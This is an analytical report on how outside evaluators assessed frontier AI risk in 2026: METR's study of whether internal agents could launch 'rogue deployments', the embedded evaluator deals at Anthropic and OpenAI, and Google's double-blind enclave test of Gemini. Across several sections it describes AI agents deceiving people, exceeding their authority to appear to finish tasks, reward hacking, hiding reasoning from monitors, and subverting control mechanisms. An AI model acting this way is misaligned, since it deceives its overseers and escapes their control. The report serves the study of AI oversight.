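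A reviewer who works only from the report can find gaps in its reasoning but can rarely detect factual errors. In 2025, METR's request for something that was not in the draft exposed the mistake about the chain of thought. The October review therefore supports "low" less strongly than the 2025 review did, even though Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review.

METR sometimes contradicts Anthropic. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's own conclusions are harder to contest. Anthropic's internal review team saw much of the same material, but its members work for Anthropic. Everyone else can dispute only METR's reasoning about the public text.

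### The Frontier Risk Report

METR itself chose the question for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It asked whether the AI agents that companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

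Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report from the remaining material. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

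METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so these limits offered only short-term reassurance.

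The evidence came from several kinds of source, and METR could check some of them much better than others:

| Question | METR's own tests and public evidence | Evidence from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's; eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure; public reports of real-world performance | How staff used agents internally |
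| Motive: would they attempt harm? | Cheating in METR's tests; incidents in published system cards | Incidents reported privately; details of training; the companies' own adversarial tests |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Four benchmarks of how well models perform without written reasoning; experiments on how misleading that reasoning can be | Model architecture; monitoring arrangements; statements about how the companies had trained the models' reasoning |

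Where progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting an adversary. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This is reassuring only to the extent that companies notice such incidents and report them.

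METR's conclusion that agents could plausibly start something small depends little on company statements, because METR saw for itself that models cheat and can do long software projects. Its conclusion that they could not hide something large depends more on the companies. Part of METR's case was that the models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down where monitors could read them. To support this, METR used information about the models' architecture and statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

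"Intentionally" is as narrow a word here as "direct" was in OpenAI's answers about GPT-5. If one company had accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought, METR would have had less reason to trust the monitoring at that company. The upper limit would then be less certain, but METR's own tests of performance without written reasoning and its finding that agents were poor at stealth would still support it.

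### What the redaction summary statement covers

METR opens the Frontier Risk Report with what it calls a redaction summary statement, in which it states that, except where noted in the report, no additional redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions. If a company had redacted something important, METR would have had to say so in a "qualified" statement or add an explicit note in the text.

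METR decided what counted as important, and it describes that decision as subjective. It acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, but it did not consider these important enough to qualify the statement or add a note. Readers therefore cannot tell from an unqualified statement whether companies removed anything, or how much. If they trust METR's judgement, they can infer that any missing material would probably not have changed the conclusions, but the statement offers very little to readers who doubt that judgement, because it depends on it.

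The word "qualified" comes from financial auditing, where a qualification can concern evidence that the auditor never obtained. METR's statement instead covers evidence that METR had and the reader lacks. If a company had refused to show METR its training records, the report would have contained nothing from them to redact, and the redaction summary statement could still have been clean. The reader would need a separate notice of the scope limitation to learn about the refusal.

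A statement that admits an important redaction is more informative, because readers know that part of the argument is missing and can discount the conclusion accordingly. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's warning that some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk had been redacted.

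### Silent exit

METR was unusually frank about the weaknesses of the Frontier Risk Report, although it put many of them in a footnote. The most serious weakness is that any company could leave the exercise for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce that the company had left.

This creates a selection effect, because the companies that remain may differ from those that began. In a hypothetical case, ten companies start and METR finds a serious problem at three. A company with a good private report has a 95% chance of staying, and a company with a bad one has a 40% chance. On average, about eight companies will appear in the public report, and about one of them will have the problem. The apparent rate falls from 30% to about 15%, although METR has written nothing false. The timing makes this worse, since a company could read METR's private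 report about it before deciding whether to approve anything.

Outsiders don't know whether any company left. The four that METR names, all of which stayed, are among the leading developers. The selection effect matters little for the finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, because a company's absence would hardly make the agents at the remaining four safer. It matters more for the upper limit, because a company whose agents could have hidden a large deployment would have had a strong reason to leave. The limit is therefore evidence about these four companies, not the whole industry.

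The right to leave may also have affected how METR treated the companies that stayed, because it had to keep them in the exercise while negotiating over redactions. METR writes that it offered silent exit partly because it needed good relations with companies, and that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capability or safety, which also makes it harder for readers to identify a company with unusually poor safeguards. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

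METR stands by its conclusions despite all this. It argues that the exercise gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier ones, and was an excellent step towards a form of assessment others could repeat. In the later *Progress Report*, METR went further, saying that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it state a limit on risk without the caveats of earlier projects. That is a fair description of the tests, which no longer depended on one model and one company's answers, but it is too generous to the process, because any company could have left without the public finding out.

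A reader who commented under METR's online summary thought the footnote might be the most important part of the report. The commenter believed that METR needs its relationship with the companies more than they need its evaluation. The comment slightly overstates the case by saying METR holds back unflattering claims to preserve relationships, since METR does this only with claims that are also weak and of little relevance. But the point about bargaining power is hard to answer. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million raised in six months, so METR is not short of money, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model.

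In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators such as METR should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists do not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. She thinks scientists will still have to trust that evaluators are not lying. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, she argues, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a company can get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, accepts that limited staff time and the need to protect intellectual property will always prevent some evidence from being published.

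Her standard would help with redactions, because readers could judge more of the evidence themselves, but not with silent exit, because a company that leaves takes its evidence with it. To address silent exit, METR would need to name the participants on the first day, much as Anthropic let it do during the Opus 4.6 review.

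## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI: who decides what may be published

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He also pledged to let independent observers evaluate Anthropic's most powerful models from inside the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised outside evaluators similar access, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. He called it "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story.

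An evaluator with an employee's access could check many of the answers that METR had to take on trust in 2025. It could also examine more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught failures like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models a company uses only internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment.

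Giving evaluators good access is of limited use to the public if the developer controls what they write. According to a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, OpenAI had the final say over what its system cards included from outside evaluators' reports. As late as June 2026, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

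### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

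METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic does not have the veto over them that it had over METR's review of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may say publicly what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the material.

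Anthropic seems to have shifted its position somewhat to reach these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that all developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access.

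Accounts of the agreement differ on how it treats customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The Reuters report describes all three as off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version from the same day, treats them as grounds for redaction and mentions only "certain" details of architecture. UA.News also treats them as grounds for redaction. METR can still judge how material affects the conclusion if it can read but not publish it. If METR cannot read the material, there is a scope limitation, and METR can only warn readers that something is missing.

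This could matter most for information about architecture, which METR relied on in its Frontier Risk Report to argue that models could not hide long chains of reasoning. Without it, METR would have to base the argument on its own tests or on Anthropic's word.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But those inspectors have legal powers and banks do not choose them, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Experts told Reuters that this kind of choice raises concerns about evaluators' independence at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

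### Three tiers, and a paid evaluator

Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the top tier, so far only METR, have similar publication rights and also get access like an employee's.

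SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that lost a day of testing on Astra, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Until Anthropic grants those rights, it can block a critical SecureBio review, so not every outside evaluator at Anthropic has METR's freedom to publish.

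Anthropic pays for its separate arrangement with the consulting company Accenture. Under the partnership, announced on 18 September, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that embedded specialists will have access "comparable to an employee's". They would follow models through training, speak to staff and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, although Anthropic was still working out the details. In October, Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

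AFP reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic says that it is funding Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, the signatories wanted an evaluator that no frontier AI company owns or governs, that does no other significant commercial business with those companies, and that does not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

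A fixed fee for Accenture would satisfy the condition about payment. The condition about other business could be harder to meet, because Accenture earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI sold by the developers it evaluates. METR is in a better position on funding, since it says it takes none from AI companies or their executives. Its critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, point instead to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The letter's three conditions do not cover such personal ties.

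### OpenAI's four assessors

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one principle, the company should have time to fix problems that assessors find before the findings are published. The agreements followed on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and timing publication.

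OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research lab that studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside models as they run). Their tasks and terms differ considerably. The comparison below draws on passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted by thezvi and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and on the assessors' own statements.

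| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, selected staff | Four months; agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and testing, and monitoring records, all from that run | One training run in the first phase |
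| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers who can give context | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

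METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. But OpenAI states in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will work on-site to find out how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). The pilot lasts six weeks, or about 30 business days, which is more than the 20 that the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, describes as often necessary. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would learn how test results influence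 decisions to release a model.

Goodfire is helping OpenAI more than auditing it, and thezvi thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal kept Goodfire from breaching the open letter's condition about ownership, but its findings are still best treated mainly as technical research done with OpenAI.

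### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. The team will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert these mechanisms.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
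- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on the training claim and another on the other three.

Apollo will have some of the evidence it needs to test these claims itself. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, the results of reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate versions of models. Apollo could compare the rewards with the reasoning to look for the kind of error that OpenAI found in its own past training, where graders had read the chain of thought. In 2025, METR could only ask whether such training pressure existed.

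OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to redact parts of its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It has agreed not to do either simply because the material is unfavourable. That promise will be hard to enforce, because most unfavourable evidence about an unreleased model is also confidential, and OpenAI could honestly give confidentiality as the reason.

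Apollo's protection is the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can say how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It can also list the questions it could not assess. This right goes further than METR's redaction summary statement, which covers only redactions. It resembles the PCAOB's rule that an auditor's exception should concern the possible effects of what is missing.

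Apollo's terms are stricter about what OpenAI employees say. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for this rule. Employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a request for attestation gives someone at the company a reason to check. In 2025, for example, a follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to discover that its answer about the chain of thought was wrong. But the company's word has a different role in a financial audit, where a written representation is never sufficient evidence on its own and an auditor can use what junior staff say without management's permission. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI's attestation is enough to make an employee's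 statement publishable, and OpenAI will presumably find it easier to attest to favourable statements. If OpenAI declines to confirm an unfavourable statement that Apollo cannot prove, Apollo cannot publish it.

### An employee says that a safeguard was off

Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that the monitor watching the company's internal AI agents was off for a weekend.

At Anthropic, the engineer can tell METR directly, and METR can look for evidence in the company's internal systems. If METR finds that the monitor was off, it can publish this as an incident without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic could require METR to remove a customer's data or a protected technical detail, but METR could object publicly. If METR finds no evidence either way, what it may publish is less clear. Neither CNA nor UA.News describes an attestation requirement at Anthropic, but neither discusses employees'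 statements specifically, so the agreement may contain a rule about them.

An evaluator in Anthropic's lowest tier would need the company's permission to publish the same fact. A middle-tier evaluator could publish it without permission but would have less internal evidence to confirm the engineer's account.

OpenAI chooses which employees are approved to speak to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. If an engineer who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, according to NPR. This requirement would probably deter an engineer who wanted to speak in confidence.

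If the conversation goes ahead, Apollo can try to confirm the statement. It has access to monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, but the list of alerts would be empty whether the monitor was off or the agents had behaved well. Apollo would need something like a log of when the monitor was running, and OpenAI may have a reason to withhold that or consider it outside the agreed scope. If Apollo gets the log, it can publish the finding, though OpenAI may ask it to redact the log.

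Without the log, Apollo has to ask for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms that the monitor was off, Apollo can publish that statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and say that it weakens the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. It is unclear how specific Apollo could be. The most useful wording for readers would be "except for any attempts that a working monitor might have flagged that weekend", but this would reveal most of what the engineer said. With a vaguer notice, readers would know to trust the claim less but not why.

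The other assessors at OpenAI would be less likely to reveal the lapse. METR might notice a gap in the monitoring records, but only if the lapse affected the one training run it is examining. Transluce is reviewing alignment tests, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire would be working mainly for the researchers who might already know about it.

A court could treat the engineer's statement differently. Under Rule 801(d)(2)(D) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an employee's statement about their work, made while they were employed, is not hearsay when offered against the employer. The employer does not have to confirm it first, so a jury might hear something that Apollo could not publish. Whether a contract can keep an evaluator from answering a subpoena is a separate question.

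### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Shortly before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR had been his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reports that he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied having done so.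 In an open letter reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang feared that the remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

OpenAI disputes this account. It first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures (The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). On 9 October, its research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In the same note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said that the three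 were not fired for raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They did not specify the further breach, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* points out that OpenAI also did not say whether it had told the three what the breach was.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make OpenAI's staff more cautious with assessors. The list of approved employees might help the people on it, who have clear permission to talk, but it does not help an engineer who is not on it and whose information would embarrass a manager.

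### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

The three former employees say that the November terms retreat from Altman's pledge and make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access. He had asked his colleagues why they were negotiating at all, since Altman had already promised employee-like access.

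Other critics point to differences between an assessor and an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team, and that it has set different terms for each organisation. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That may be the most important gap, because Anthropic named such checks as one purpose of embedding evaluators.

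OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI said in its announcement that the protocols were written with input from the assessors and balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the work. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, says assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

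Some of these reasons are good. Slack contains much that has nothing to do with safety, and METR now assesses two direct competitors, so each has reason to worry about what METR learns at the other. A narrow scope can also produce better evidence than broad access, if the evaluator gets everything it needs to answer its question. But these are reasons to give assessors less access than employees have, and Altman promised them access like an employee's. Anthropic had already given METR much broader access a month earlier, so OpenAI can hardly argue that no developer could do so.

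OpenAI may have met a weaker commitment. It says the assessments support its obligations under the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. He and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin welcome the projects as a first step. Apollo, which had argued in September for access equivalent to an employee's, calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure.

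## Google's double-blind test of Gemini: evidence that neither side sees in full

Anthropic and OpenAI brought evaluators inside, then had to settle what the evaluators could read and publish. In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, took nearly the opposite approach. Two outside organisations tested a Gemini model without access to its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and Google did not see their questions or the model's answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot on 27 August.

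AVERI ran one test and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the other. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, supplied the questions for AVERI's test. The Singapore institute used its own questions, which were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined, a nonprofit, provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests.

The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google's announcement calls it "frontier class", which somewhat overstates its capability. It had been generally available since July 2025, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* notes that Google presented it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family.

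### Why an evaluator would hide its questions

A model that has trained on the test questions may score well from memory, a problem called contamination. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface sends the developer every question in readable form. The developer can promise not to keep them, and Isaac and colleagues say such promises have long kept outside evaluators' questions confidential. But the evaluator still has to trust that no question will end up in later training data, even by accident.

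The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but it would need a copy of the weights, which are expensive to produce and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the pilot, that they know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator unencrypted frontier weights just to protect a benchmark.

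They also cite a different abuse, in which a company tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard, then published the top scorer. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta, before the release of Llama 4. Hiding the questions does not prevent this. It might even make it easier, because a developer could run many versions of a model on the same secret test without spoiling the questions. The evaluator would need to publish the total number of runs.

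### How the enclave works

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor. It encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The enclave uses this key for hardware attestation. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs a report containing the hashes. Before sending anything secret, each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. Each side also sends the enclave a fresh random number, which must appear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

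A hash is only informative if somebody knows which software it corresponds to. The design of Trask and colleagues therefore calls for reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code and get an identical file with the same hash. Without this, a user would know that some fixed program was running but not which one. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* points out that an enclave guarantees faithful execution of whatever program it is given.

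The hardest part is that both sides want to bring secret code as well as secret data. Google does not want to publish the program that runs Gemini, and an evaluator may want to hide how it scores answers. But if AVERI cannot read Google's program, it cannot rule out that the program copies the questions and sends them out. The proposed solution lets each side black out sensitive passages, while a tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden code uses only operations from an agreed list. These are elementary steps, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none can reach the network. Google's trade secret would be how it combines them.

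Trask and colleagues set out the whole procedure in seven steps:

| Step | What happens | Who can see what |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model; the evaluator gathers its questions and its own code | Each side sees only its own material |
| 2. Launch | One side starts the enclave and pays for it | Neither can look inside; whoever started it has the extra power to switch it off |
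| 3. Attestation | Each side asks the enclave for a signed report | Both see the hashes of the software |
| 4. Rehearsal (optional) | The sides exchange a mock model and mock questions, so that their programs will fit together | Both see the mock versions |
| 5. Upload | Each side sends its code and secret material to the enclave over an encrypted connection | Neither sees the other's secret material |
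| 6. Approval | Each side reviews the other's code | Both see the unredacted code and the confirmation about the hidden passages |
| 7. Execution and release | The enclave runs the code once both sides have approved it | Only the agreed recipients see the result |

A 2024 trial had tested the basic machinery without using secret material. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied an open-source model in place of one of its own, and the UK institute hosted the test data. The model was GPT-2 and the test had five rows. MINT Research reports that transferring the material and running the test took 1 minute 11 seconds. The main advance in 2026 was that two organisations put real secrets into the enclave.

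### AVERI's run

AVERI used questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. The test ran on a Google Cloud machine with one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and a host processor that used Intel's memory encryption.

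AVERI encrypted the questions, and after the run it decrypted the model's answers and its staff graded them. In the diagram of the general method, the enclave sends the evaluator only aggregate figures. AVERI had better evidence because it could read each answer, reconsider doubtful grades and look for patterns that aggregate figures would not show.

It then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's account of the pilot report by AVERI's Carly Tryens. Nobody published a safety score, so the public has no conclusion about Gemini's safety, only the participants' claim that the method worked. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

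AVERI was reasonably independent. Its director, Brundage, says it took no compensation for the work, and AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives. It does accept credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind.

The accounts give much less detail about the second test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that the Singapore institute ran it after AVERI's test and that Google could not see the questions or answers in that test either.

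### Google's place in the chain of trust

Enclaves were designed to protect a customer from a dishonest cloud provider. Trask and colleagues say the provider could break the guarantees only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. In this pilot, however, Google was both the cloud provider and the company being examined, and the pilot fell short of the design in ways that required more trust in Google.

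The most important shortfall was that some of Google's proprietary code remained in the system, and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". The engineers judged that running Gemini entirely on open-source components would take too much effort for the project. Google told AVERI that some code was unchecked, and AVERI accepted this. But that code handled AVERI's questions, which the list of permitted operations was supposed to protect. The model communicated with the other software over a channel inside the machine, so it may have had no route to the network, but Trask and colleagues do not offer this as a substitute for inspection.

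AVERI also could not independently derive the operating system's hash. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. However, each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can compile the source into an identical file. AVERI could only check that the hash matched the one Google had published.

Finally, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report in the pilot, although the design calls for each side to verify it independently, without a central service. AVERI therefore relied partly on Google to confirm that Google's cloud was running the right software. This partly resembles circular evidence, although part of the attestation chain still relied on Intel and NVIDIA hardware.

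Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical report supports a weaker claim. It would have been very hard for a question to leak by accident, since nobody at Google is likely to extract data from an enclave inadvertently. A deliberate leak would have required somebody at Google to misuse code or services that AVERI could not fully check. This is a real improvement on a promise not to keep logs, because accidental contamination is probably the more common problem, but it falls short of the cryptographic guarantee in the announcement.

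### What a successful attestation leaves open

The attestation could not have ruled out that Google loaded a more cautious version of Flash-Lite than the one its customers use, because it covers the software in the enclave, and the weights were loaded afterwards as data. If Google had done this, every check would still have passed: the chip would have been genuine, the software hashes would have matched, and AVERI would have graded real answers to its real questions. There is no suggestion that Google did so.

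Trask and colleagues do not describe any comparison between the weights in the enclave and those in Google's commercial service. Evaluators also struggle to check that the tested model matches the released one when no enclave is involved. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that developers submit a version extremely similar to the one they will release, but calls verifying the similarity "a nontrivial problem".

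One remedy is for the enclave to hash the weights and sign the result. An inspector could later hash the weights on the developer's servers and compare the two hashes. A match would be strong evidence that the weights are the same, but a mismatch would be ambiguous, because a trivial change to the file alters the hash as much as retraining does. Even a match would cover only the weights, not the filters, instructions and tools that Google adds to the product.

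*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, makes the more ambitious proposal of running the benchmark in an enclave and then letting users verify that they are interacting with the model that passed. The team built a prototype. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the related idea of requiring every use of a model to pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logging. Either approach would extend the attestation from the test to the product, though the developer would have to run its commercial service in enclaves too.

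Attestation also does not show whether the test is any good. The AILuminate questions might be a poor sample of what dangerous users ask, or AVERI's staff might have graded harshly. If AVERI marks an answer as unsafe, Google cannot read the question or the answer, so it cannot show that the grade is wrong, and without an example it cannot easily fix the fault. This difficulty did not arise with METR's reviews, where the company knew more than the evaluator. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, makes the general point that private benchmarks are an attempt to avoid contamination but bring trust problems of their own.

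Grading by a second organization would help. MLCommons had supplied the questions, so it or another body could regrade a sample of the answers without telling Google anything. AVERI's representatives had sat on the working groups that produced the criteria for a violation, which is another reason to choose a grader from elsewhere.

The test also depends on the hardware. Someone could forge an attestation if a chip's secret numbers leaked or the manufacturer mishandled the keys behind its certificates. The lowest layers of software on the processor are closed, so users must trust the manufacturer about those too. Trask and colleagues argue that this trust is limited, because those layers are the same for every customer and an operator cannot alter them to target one victim. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could use them to target AVERI alone, but a flaw in the chip would affect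 everyone who used it.

They also speculate that enclaves could help with tests of very advanced models. They suggest that if a model tried to change its weights or its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. This seems too optimistic, because they warn earlier in the report that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash. A model that found a similar opening could presumably do so too, unless the system kept measuring itself throughout the run.

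### The alternative of zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. It would let a developer prove a test result with mathematics, so nobody would have to trust a chip manufacturer or a cloud provider.

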